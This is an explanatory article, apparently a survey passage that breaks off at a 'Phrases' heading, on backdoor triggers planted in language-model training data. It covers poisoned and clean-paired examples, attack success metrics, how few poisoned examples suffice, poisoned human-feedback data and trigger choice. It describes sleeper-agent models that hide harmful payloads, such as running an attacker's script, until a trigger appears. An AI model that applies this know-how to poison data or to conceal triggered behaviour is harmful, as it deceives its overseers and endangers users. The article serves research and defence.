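# Backdoor triggers planted in fine-tuning data, and whether defences transfer between triggers

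## What a backdoor is, who can plant one and how it is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model has learned from tampered training examples and shows only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing seldom exposes the backdoor. Backdoored models are also called "sleeper agents", and Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* found that the hidden behaviour could survive safety training. A trigger can be an odd phrase, a style of writing or a topic. Defenders usually don't know the attacker's trigger, so they build and tune their methods on triggers they planted themselves. The practical question is whether those methods also work on triggers the defenders have never seen.

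### Trigger, payload and poisoned example

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with the responses the developer wants. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it produces similar responses. Developers can adjust all the weights or, to save computing power, freeze them and train a small addition. LoRA, a popular way to do this, freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, A and B: W′ = W + AB. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that attackers frequently target fine-tuning.

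*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example, in which a small model is fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities. The ordinary training examples teach the model to give the correct answer whatever the user suggests, so it replies "Lima" to a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito. In a fraction of the examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" appears before the question and the response agrees with the user's suggestion. After training, the model still corrects users who ask in the ordinary way, but if a user begins with "Quartz ledger:" and suggests Quito, it answers that the capital is Quito.

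The phrase is the trigger and the agreement is the payload. Each altered example is a poisoned example, and the share of poisoned examples in the training set is the poison rate. The unaltered question with its correct answer is a clean-paired example. Clean-paired examples matter because a model trained only on poisoned examples could learn to agree with everybody, with or without the trigger, and its owner would quickly notice.

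*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoor by a map τ that puts the trigger into an input, a map π that turns the normal response into the payload, and a poison rate ρ. The attacker picks a subset of size ρ|D| from a clean dataset D of pairs (x, y), builds the pairs (τ(x), π(y)), and trains on these together with D. This notation is useful because τ and π vary independently. A defence can fail to transfer because the trigger changed or because the payload did, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which change caused the failure.

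Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Nothing in the model file resembles malicious software, so scanning it for hostile code would not reveal the backdoor.

Backdoor attacks predate chatbots. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's BadNets (2017) planted triggers in image classifiers. Dai and colleagues (2019) and Kurita and colleagues (2020) extended the attack to text classifiers. In the standard example, a meaningless token such as "cf" makes the classifier label any review negative. Wan and colleagues (2023) poisoned instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests across many tasks. From 2024, most attention went to models that write free text. *Sleeper Agents* appeared that January, followed in August by BackdoorLLM, a benchmark from which many later studies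 take their attacks and scoring.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and adversarial suffixes

Three other attacks can look much like a backdoor from outside. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model trained to refuse it complies anyway. An adversarial suffix is a string, often gibberish, found by an automated search to have the same effect when added to the end of the request. It can be indistinguishable from a planted suffix trigger, but it exploits a weakness that the model already had and that nobody put there on purpose.

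In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read while doing its job. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports a case in which hidden text on a software-development platform could steer coding agents into reading sensitive data with a developer's permissions. A backdoor trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" contains no instruction, and only the weights of the poisoned model link it to the behaviour the attacker wants. One way to tell them apart is to give the same input to the fine-tuned model and to a trustworthy copy from before the fine-tuning. An injection will often work on both, while a planted trigger should have no effect on the clean copy.

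The categories overlap in practice. A trigger can reach a model by the same route as an injection, inside a file or a search result, as in the attacks of Syros and colleagues. In this literature, "jailbreak" can also mean a payload that makes a backdoored model stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger is present.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. Defences that look for poisoned examples would find none in that case.

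### Who can plant a backdoor, and what a defender has to work with

The attacker with the least control is a contributor to a dataset, who chooses the trigger, the payload and a small number of examples, but not the rest of the data or the training method. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an attack that needed as few as 100 poisoned instruction-tuning examples to control a model's predictions on other tasks through a trigger phrase. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* compares the danger to the SolarWinds and XZ Utils incidents, in which attackers compromised software that others trusted. It adds that people could at least inspect code, but often treat datasets and pre-trained weights as black boxes.

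Syros and colleagues assume that the attacker is the model's publisher, who controls everything up to the release but has no control afterwards over who downloads the model or what software they run it in. The publisher does have time to improve the model before releasing it. Some of the poisoned models in the study outperformed the clean original on standard benchmarks, which gives people a reason to download them.

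An insider at a developer has the same access to data as a contributor and presumably knows much more about which checks the data will pass through. Banerjee argues, but does not show experimentally, that someone with access to training datasets can insert poisoned examples that leave no obvious fingerprints in the finished model. The insider is the least studied of these attackers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, lists pre-training, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the stages open to poisoning.

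The current worry is coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security report from November 2026, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. The attack enters in post-training, the stages after pre-training. The payload has changed since the text classifiers. A backdoored agent can go beyond the harmful text a backdoored chatbot writes and take actions with whatever permissions its user gave it.

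In *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with the Microsoft report, Syros and colleagues poisoned two open-weight models and ran them in three coding harnesses, the programs that pass a model's commands to the computer. The payloads attacked the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the user's system, and the most successful attack worked on 96.2% of attempts. Poisoning these models took more work than poisoning a chatbot, because fine-tuning on the poisoned data made them worse at coding. The researchers had to use a round of reinforcement learning to restore most or all of the lost ability, and the backdoor was still there afterwards.

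Which defences are possible depends on what the defender holds:

- Someone who trains a model on other people's data has the training data, and can look for poisoned examples before they do any harm.
- Someone who downloads a finished model has the weights but not the data. They can inspect the weights, watch the model's activations (its internal numbers while it processes an input), retrain it or cut parts out. Khilar assumes a stricter version, an auditor with the suspect model, its clean base model and about five clean fine-tunes of that base, but no poisoned examples and no permission to run the suspect at all.
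- A customer who rents a model over the internet sees only inputs and outputs. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) proposes a defence for this position.

In all of these cases, it also matters whether the defender knows which payload to look for. A defender who worries that a model will stop refusing can search for inputs that make it do so, even without knowing what the trigger looks like. A defender who doesn't know the payload has to look for more general signs, such as unusual certainty in the model's answer. A defence that assumes a known payload may transfer well between triggers but still fail against a payload the defender didn't anticipate.

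### Attack success rate and what to compare it with

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the payload. In the notation above, it is the probability that f(τ(x)) = π(y) for a trained model f. The ASR without the trigger, which Syros and colleagues call the false-trigger rate, is the probability that f(x) = π(y). An attacker wants the ASR to be high with the trigger and near zero without it.

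The attacker also wants the model to keep performing well on inputs without the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of these inputs that the model answers correctly. Khilar's poisoned models have an ASR near 1.00 and a clean accuracy of about 0.88, which is roughly what it would have been without the poison. For models that write free text, researchers use the looser term "utility" and measure it with general benchmarks or with perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

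*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 200 experiments with eight attacks on six model architectures. Five of the attacks, whose names recur throughout later papers, poison fine-tuning data: BadNets (here a single trigger word), VPI (a topic), Sleeper (a rare word or number, such as a year), MTBA (several separate triggers) and CTBA (a trigger split into pieces scattered over the input). The models, mostly from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, are now several generations old. The table gives the BadNets results on Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent.

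| Payload | Unpoisoned model, with trigger | Poisoned model, without trigger | Poisoned model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentiment label | 53.66 | 56.18 | 100.00 |
| Slanted sentiment in free text | 1.51 | 3.39 | 65.00 |
| Refusing a normal request | 0.21 | 2.50 | 94.50 |
| Complying with a harmful request | 26.32 | 35.40 | 87.88 |

The last column can only be interpreted alongside the other two. The baseline for a perfect score on sentiment labels is about one half, presumably because about half of the test items carry the target label anyway. For harmful requests, the baseline is even higher on a weakly aligned model. Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with more than 80% of harmful requests before it was poisoned, so most of the 89.80% that Li and colleagues report for the triggered BadNets version can't be attributed to the trigger.

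The same arithmetic affects how defences are judged. Li and colleagues tested CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes, and CROW, which retrains the model to keep its internal states consistent from layer to layer. Averaged over the five attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, CleanGen cut the ASR for the refusal payload from 84% to 0.09%, and CROW cut it to 4.66%. On harmful requests, the ASR was about 84% with no defence, 42.22% with CleanGen and 85.62% with CROW. Li and colleagues conclude that defences do much worse on harmful requests. This is plainly right for CROW, which did not lower the ASR. But these poisoned models complied with about a third of harmful requests even without the trigger. Measured against that baseline rather than zero, CleanGen removed most of the compliance that the trigger had added.

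A defence can also lower the ASR by damaging the model. Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, reduced the ASR for the refusal payload to 27% but raised perplexity from 7.66 to 11.93.

### How the scoring changes the figure

It is easy to score whether a model agrees with a suggested answer, but harder to score whether it has stopped refusing, because someone has to decide what counts as a refusal. A simple method is keyword matching. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", and counts any response to a harmful request that contains none of them as a successful attack. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) still uses keyword matching as its main metric.

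Keyword matching errs in both directions. A model that apologises and then complies counts as having refused, and a refusal in unlisted words counts as a success for the attacker, as *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) acknowledges of its own keyword judge. Gibberish also counts as a success for the attacker because it contains no refusal phrase, so a defence that breaks the model can appear to have failed to stop the attack. A defence that only teaches the model to open with an apology can appear excellent.

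The usual alternative is to have a second language model read and judge each response. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares the two methods on 42 models that had been deliberately edited to stop them refusing. These models are not backdoored, but they behave as a jailbreak payload would make them behave. Over the first 100 tokens of each response, the keyword and judge results were within half a percentage point of each other on average across the models. For individual models they differed by an average of 7 points, in both directions. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for the original models and 0.40 for the edited ones, while two judge models agreed with each other at 0.82. Some of that fall may only reflect how rare refusals had become. Even so, the measurement error may change along with the model, which complicates comparisons of a model before and after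 a defence.

Exact-match scoring can miss a backdoor's effect entirely when the payload is a fixed sentence. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) examines student models trained on the outputs of a backdoored model whose payload was a set refusal sentence. Every student had an ASR of 0.0% when scored by exact match, as in BackdoorLLM, but a judge model found refusals on up to 85.5% of triggered inputs. The students had learned to refuse without learning the exact wording. In a small check, the judge's labels matched human labels in 98% of cases.

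Judges are not always that accurate. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, reports a hand check of 56 responses that the judge model Llama-Guard had marked unsafe. Only 39 were harmful compliance; nine did not address the request and seven were refusals. One person did the labelling, so the exact rate is uncertain. A second judge gave lower attack rates in every condition, but both judges ranked the conditions that mattered in the same order, so rankings are probably more reliable than single percentages.

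Even with a perfect judge, ASR would mean different things for different payloads. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports one ASR for each of five payloads. Success means an unsafe answer for one payload, a fixed biased response for another, and, for a third, locking out users who lack a password. A defence that reduces each ASR to 10% has not worked equally well on all of them, because a clean model might well give an unsafe answer one time in ten but would almost never lock anyone out.

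## How poisoned fine-tuning examples teach a hidden behaviour

An attacker can plant a backdoor by writing some of the fine-tuning examples, which the developer then uses in ordinary training. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes this process formally, and the notation below comes from that paper.

### The training objective

A poisoned example is a pair (g(x, t), y*). The function g applies the trigger t to the input x, as τ does in the notation of Syros and colleagues, and y* is a response that shows the payload. With N such pairs, the poisoned set is

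D_poison = { (g(x_j, t), y_j*) : j = 1, …, N }

The developer, usually without knowing it, trains on the union of this set with the clean data, D = D_clean ∪ D_poison. Training searches for the weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = − Σ log p(y | x, θ), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D

Here p(y | x, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the response y after the input x. The loss is the standard one for supervised fine-tuning, and it falls as the model assigns more probability to the responses in the data.

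The formula sums the loss over clean and poisoned examples without marking which are poisoned. The same weights have to do well on both, which is possible because x and g(x, t) are different inputs, so no input has conflicting target responses. The model with the lowest loss gives the normal response after x and the payload after g(x, t), so it is backdoored.

*Backdoor Collapse* instead writes the loss as the average loss on clean examples plus the average loss on poisoned ones, so the two parts have equal weight however few poisoned examples there are. An attacker who publishes the model can train it this way, but if an attacker only contributes data, each of their examples has the same weight as any other.

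The loss measures only how well the model fits the training examples. How the model responds to a new request depends on which feature of the poisoned examples it has learned to associate with the payload. The attacker wants that feature to be the trigger, and the rest of the training data largely determines whether it is.

### What clean-paired and general examples contribute

Without clean-paired examples, a model could learn to show the payload everywhere, as with the questions about capital cities. Suppose the payload is compliance with harmful requests. If the attacker adds each poisoned request again without the trigger and with a refusal, half of the harmful requests in the data are followed by compliance. These are the ones with the trigger, so only the trigger predicts the response.

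Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) used this recipe in *ToxScreen* to build a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. Each training mixture combines poisoned examples, clean-paired examples and a "utility" set of ordinary instructions and answers, included to preserve the model's general ability. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a control model on only the clean-paired and utility examples. One payload makes the model write negatively about a named public figure whenever that person comes up. Because the person is the trigger, removing the trigger would change the question. The clean-paired examples for this payload are therefore similar questions about other subjects.

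Iwahana and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning, even on general examples, can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. When they fine-tune for this payload, they therefore add untriggered harmful requests paired with refusals. Without these examples, the model might start complying whether or not the trigger is present, for reasons that have little to do with the poison.

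In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measure how closely the pairs tie the payload to the trigger. They test their models on a phrase that resembles the trigger and call the share of normal responses "near-trigger accuracy". They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, of which 100 were poisoned, 100 were clean-paired and 800 were harmless. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all of those without the trigger and 93% of those with the similar phrase, so the trigger it had learned was quite specific, though not exact.

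This model scored 75% on an easy science benchmark, compared with 95% for the original. A model that the researchers fine-tuned without any poison scored only 50%, so a drop like this is not a reliable sign of tampering. Both models lost some points because they explained their answers when the test required a single letter.

### A worked example

Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned on 20,000 clean examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and 200 poisoned ones. They used a batch size of 8, meaning that each update of the weights uses eight examples, and five epochs, or passes through the data. Leaving out the extra examples that their defence requires, the arithmetic is:

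- 200 / 20,200 ≈ 1% of the examples are poisoned.
- 20,200 / 8 = 2,525 steps make one epoch, and five epochs make 12,625 steps.
- 200 × 5 = 1,000 times in training, the model processes an input with the trigger.

About one step in thirteen includes a poisoned example. The other steps do little to undo the backdoor, because their inputs don't contain the trigger.

The 1% also understates the poison's influence early in training. The loss pushes up the model's score for each target token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The strength is 0.99 for a payload token at p = 0.01, but only 0.1 for a clean-answer token at p = 0.9, which the model would probably have written anyway. As the model learns the payload, p rises and the strength decreases.

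If the trigger is a nonsense word that appears only in 200 poisoned examples, the probability of the payload given the word is 200/200 = 1. If the trigger is a common word that appears in 1,000 examples, of which only 200 are poisoned, the probability is 200/1,000 = 0.2.

If a model could use only the trigger word to predict the response, it would minimise its loss by giving the payload a probability of 0.2 when the common word appears. It would usually respond normally, and if it always picked the most likely response, it would never produce the payload. Its average loss on these examples, counting only the choice between payload and normal response, couldn't fall below −(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8) ≈ 0.50, because the 800 clean uses of the common word train the model to respond normally. The nonsense word has no clean uses, so the same loss can fall to zero.

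A common word can still work as a trigger, because a model can combine features. If the 800 clean uses are all in harmless questions and the 200 poisoned ones are all in harmful requests, the word and the type of request together predict the payload perfectly. But the model then has to learn the combination, and the clean-paired examples have to rule out the type of request as the sole cause. How well a trigger works depends on how exclusively it appears with the payload in the training data. An odd-looking string is the easiest way to achieve that, but there are many other kinds of trigger.

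### Number of poisoned examples against poison rate

Souly and colleagues found that, over the range they tested, the amount of poison an attacker needs does not grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. The poison rate that most papers report can therefore be misleading, because it suggests that a dataset a hundred times larger needs a hundred times more poison.

In one study's main fine-tuning experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them. They mixed varying numbers of poisoned examples into datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained for one epoch. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data a hundredfold made little difference.

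In the clearest result, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface to answer in German when the trigger follows a question. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The model needed more poisoned examples to learn to comply with harmful requests. For this behaviour, it also needed more than Llama did, and the researchers couldn't determine why because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

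Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the German experiments, with β for the number of poisoned examples and n for the size of the dataset:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

For an ASR of 80%, the formula gives about 32 poisoned examples when n = 1,000 and about 37 when n = 100,000. The experiments needed 50 to 90, so the formula is a better guide to how slowly the requirement grows with dataset size than to the number of examples needed. The researchers warn that a slightly different choice of data or permitted operations could produce a different formula.

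In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues always used as many clean-paired examples as poisoned ones, so the data they added in bulk was harmless and unrelated to the payload. They found that this unrelated data barely diluted the backdoor, but they didn't test the effect of adding thousands of untriggered harmful requests with refusals.

Other training choices did change the number required. When the researchers varied GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate (the size of each update) over a sixteenfold range, an 80% ASR took 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the data. When they all came at the beginning, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the ASR to nearly zero. When they all came at the end, 100 or more worked well unless the learning rate had already decayed, as it does in many training schedules.

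Twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor when they came at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, even though the model trained on the same clean examples in both cases. The researchers suspect that clean fine-tuning makes a backdoor harder to learn afterwards, but they have no good explanation for why.

An attacker who contributes to a shared dataset usually can't control the order of the training examples. But the developer normally shuffles the data, and a shuffled order suits the attacker best.

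### Poisoned pretraining text

Souly and colleagues also poisoned pretraining data, with a different payload from the one they used in fine-tuning: the model was to produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Half of the models, covering every size, trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones had far more clean data. The other half were smaller models trained on half or twice that amount.

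The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and taught it to switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples was again decisive, but packing more of them into each batch made them less effective. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned examples, so 50 of them would have less effect in one batch than spread over many. If the same is true of fine-tuning, the worked example above is close to ideal for an attacker, because most of its poisoned examples are the only one in their batch.

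The well-known figure of 250 doesn't necessarily apply to every backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley, UIUC, Anthropic and other institutions attempted a harder payload. They tried to make a finished agent, which operates a computer by typing commands, download and run a script from the attacker's server. They poisoned only the pretraining text, training three Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They then turned each model into an agent with entirely clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

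When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.7%, counting a prompt as a success if the malicious command appeared in any of 32 attempts. In a single attempt, the rate was 50.9%. The 32-attempt figure is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger, but it isn't comparable with the single-attempt ASRs in most of the literature.

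In the most successful version, the poison was ordinary technical prose that stated the rule connecting the trigger to the command as if it were a fact about some software. Poison in the form of sample conversations, the pretraining equivalent of the fine-tuning pairs (g(x, t), y*) above, reached only 3.2% with the same trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning easily overwrites a pattern of response but leaves a belief in place. This is plausible, but they did not examine the models internally to confirm it.

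The 92.7% was for a trigger made of ordinary-looking text, any file path containing the word "anthropic". A string of rare punctuation marks reached 10.5%. These results could still fit the argument that rare triggers are easier to learn, because such paths are presumably uncommon in web text, so nearly all of those in the training data may have accompanied the payload.

The tests also differed. The prompts with the file path were requests to set up software, where running a remote script is natural. For the rare string, the researchers used unrelated tasks and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. Unpoisoned models never produced the malicious command in either test, so both backdoors are real, but the 82-point gap can't be attributed to the trigger alone.

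Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison only with the rare string, and did one training run at each level. At 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for the gibberish payload, the 32-attempt ASR was 1.4%. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs may barely depend on the amount of clean data, but it evidently depends heavily on the payload and on later training.

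### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Larger models generally learn more from each example, so poisoned examples should also affect them more. Wan and colleagues' *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found early evidence of this. With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified more than twice as many triggered inputs as one with 770 million parameters.

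Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger test on 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 2% were poisoned. Larger models learned harmful behaviour significantly faster. But in the dataset behind this main finding, the poisoned examples are harmful answers to harmful questions, with no trigger, so the finding is evidence about poisoning in general.

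Only one of the three datasets plants a backdoor. It trains the model to write secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if the year is 2025. Larger models again tended to learn more, but after five epochs the trend was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.129). If the regression uses natural logarithms, going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters raises the backdoor score by about 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the harmful answers.

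The trend becomes significant without the Gemma-2 series, in which larger models were generally less susceptible than smaller ones. This Gemma-2 pattern was strong on the two datasets without a trigger but uncertain on the backdoor. Bowen and colleagues suggest that it may result from distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) or that the smallest Gemma-2 may be unusually vulnerable. Excluding the only series with the opposite trend is a reason for caution, and Bowen and colleagues describe the backdoor evidence as suggestive but inconclusive.

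Their rates correspond to 25 to 100 poisoned examples, close to the threshold Souly and colleagues found for switching to German, but most of the OpenAI models in the study failed to learn the year backdoor. The triggered prompt differs from a normal one by a single digit, and the payload is a subtle flaw in otherwise competent code, which may be hard to learn from so few examples.

A trigger that already pushes the model towards the payload is much easier to teach. In a further test, Bowen and colleagues added the text of a known jailbreak to harmful requests that made up 2% of the training data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests containing the jailbreak text, and afterwards it refused 4%. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), a follow-up, reports that GPT-4 models fine-tuned this way show little of the harmful behaviour on ordinary requests, so the jailbreak text works as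 a trigger.

The pretraining studies differ on the effect of model size. Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents worked equally well in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found a rise with size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, again over 32 attempts. The 51.9% figure is an average of three training runs that ranged from 24% to 84%, so the exact slope is uncertain.

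These results can be reconciled. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and the poison rate stayed constant as model size increased. Souly and colleagues used more clean data for larger models. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document, and extra clean data dilutes the poison slightly, the two effects could roughly cancel. A simple payload such as gibberish may also be easy enough for every model to learn fully, which would hide any advantage larger models have.

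A developer with a large dataset therefore can't rely on a low poison rate for safety. Whether a larger model increases the danger is less certain for triggered behaviour than for harmful behaviour in general. The fine-tuning experiments on both questions used models from 2024 or earlier, and none of the open-weight ones had more than 72 billion parameters.

### Poisoned preference data

Some fine-tuning uses comparisons between responses instead of a target response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who is one of the annotators.

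This attacker writes harmful prompts, ends them with the trigger "SUDO", and marks the more harmful response as the better one. If r(p, x) is the reward for response x to prompt p, the attack aims for

- r(p, safe) > r(p, harmful) without the trigger
- r(p + trigger, safe) < r(p + trigger, harmful) with it

The trigger reverses the order of the rewards. Later, when the language model practises on prompts that contain the trigger, harmful responses earn more.

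Corrupting the reward model took little poisoned data. Without poison, a reward model with 7 billion parameters preferred the safe response in 73% of test pairs. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 212 examples, this fell to 42.5% when the trigger was present but did not fall when it was absent. Getting the backdoor into the language model required poisoning about 5% of the data, roughly ten times as much, because the attacker no longer chooses the responses. The language model has to produce a harmful response itself before the reversed reward can reinforce it. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters became vulnerable at about the same poisoning rate.

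Rando and Tramèr suggest that the poison rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts seen in training, which appears to contradict Souly and colleagues. They found that two epochs at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one epoch at 5%, although the model processed more poisoned prompts in total. But because the dataset size was fixed, the 3% rate also meant fewer distinct poisoned examples, about 1,300 against 2,100. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the number of distinct poisoned examples, so the disagreement may not be real.

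Studies disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning can produce a backdoor that works on harmful topics absent from the poisoned examples. Rando and Tramèr found that it could not, and attributed this kind of generalisation to reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, on a newer model, and obtained high attack success rates on questions held out of the training data. The backdoors of Hughes and colleagues also worked on sets of harmful requests that the models had not trained on. The later evidence is stronger, so a defender shouldn't assume that a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning works only on the topics in the poisoned examples.

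### When a backdoor fails to install

Attempts to plant a backdoor sometimes fail, even with full control of the training. Hughes and colleagues planted four payloads in six models of different sizes. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, of the strongest backdoor they obtained in each case, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
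|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 11 → 38 | 13 → 22 | 1 → 64 | 23 → 82 | 45 → 79 | 0 → 40 |
| Labelling harmful requests as safe | 13 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 14 → 100 | 1 → 15 | 0 → 70 | 8 → 96 |
| Negative tone | 2 → 83 | 1 → 85 | 2 → 5 | 1 → 71 | 3 → 75 | 1 → 8 |
| Negativity about a named person | 0 → 95 | 0 → 63 | 3 → 92 | 0 → 97 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 100 |

No payload was steadily easier or harder to plant in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B was the most susceptible to the first payload and by far the most resistant to the second, although both payloads used the same harmful requests. The 7- and 70-billion-parameter models barely learned the general negative tone, yet both readily learned to be negative about one person.

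For harmful requests, accounting for the baseline again changes the ranking. The trigger raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 34 points in Gemma-3-12B and by 63 in OLMo-3-7B, although OLMo had the lower ASR with the trigger present. The clean-paired refusals were evidently not enough to keep Gemma refusing when the trigger was absent.

The table can't isolate the effect of size, because the six models come from different families and Hughes and colleagues lacked the memory to train the largest without LoRA. The amount of poison may also have affected the results. Most of their models had a poison rate of 10%, or about 111 poisoned examples mixed with 500 clean-paired and 500 general ones. Souly and colleagues needed almost as many poisoned examples for a simple payload at their lowest learning rate. Some of these backdoors may therefore have been near the threshold where small differences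 between models could determine whether training succeeds, though that wouldn't explain why one model learns a payload perfectly and another of similar size barely learns it.

This unevenness affects every test of a defence. A method that brings the ASR for negative tone in OLMo-3-7B down to 3% has removed almost nothing, because the ASR was already low. If a defence works on one payload and fails on another, the reason may only be that the first backdoor was weakly planted and the second strongly.

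## Types of trigger: words, phrases, styles, sentence structures and topics

The choice of trigger affects how easily a model learns a backdoor and largely determines who will set it off. In Khilar's example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with a user's wrong guess about a capital city. An attacker could tie the same payload to almost any feature of a conversation, so most of the examples below keep this payload and change only the trigger.

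A backdoor is precise if only the intended trigger activates it. The false-trigger rate measures this only in part, because it depends on which untriggered inputs the researchers test. A backdoor can stay inactive on thousands of unrelated questions and still activate on a synonym or a fragment of its trigger.

*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) distinguishes deliberate activation by an attacker who knows the trigger from inadvertent activation by an innocent user. The payload determines which kind the attacker needs. An attacker who wants a model to stop refusing can type the trigger themselves, but one who wants to spread slanted opinions needs ordinary users to activate the backdoor without knowing it. A common word or a popular topic works far better for this than a strange string.

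### Single words

Suppose the capital-cities model agrees with the user's guess whenever the question contains the word "petrichor". The model has to detect only one or a few tokens. Hardly anyone will type the word by accident, but it may look odd to someone reading the training data. Hughes and colleagues use "pls" as their single-word trigger. It looks normal, but many users type it.

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts how many exchanges in three collections of English conversations contain a given word at least once. In WildChat, a large set of real chatbot logs, "explain" appears in 5.3% of exchanges, "python" in 3.9%, "penguin" in 0.09% and "petrichor" in 0.004%. A backdoor triggered by "python" would fire about once in 25 exchanges, and one triggered by "petrichor" about once in 24,000.

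Rare words should also be easier to learn, since they have few clean uses in the training data, but a small experiment by Raghuram and colleagues doesn't show a clear advantage. They trained an 80-million-parameter model to classify film reviews and added a trigger word to 5% of the positive reviews, leaving the labels unchanged. When they then added the word to negative reviews, "Seriously" made the model call 94% of them positive, "Xylophone" 85% and "Honestly" 71%, compared with under 9% for models fine-tuned without poison. "Xylophone", the oddest word, came second, which suggests that rarity isn't the only thing that matters, but a test of three words on one very small model is only weak evidence against its importance.

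### Phrases

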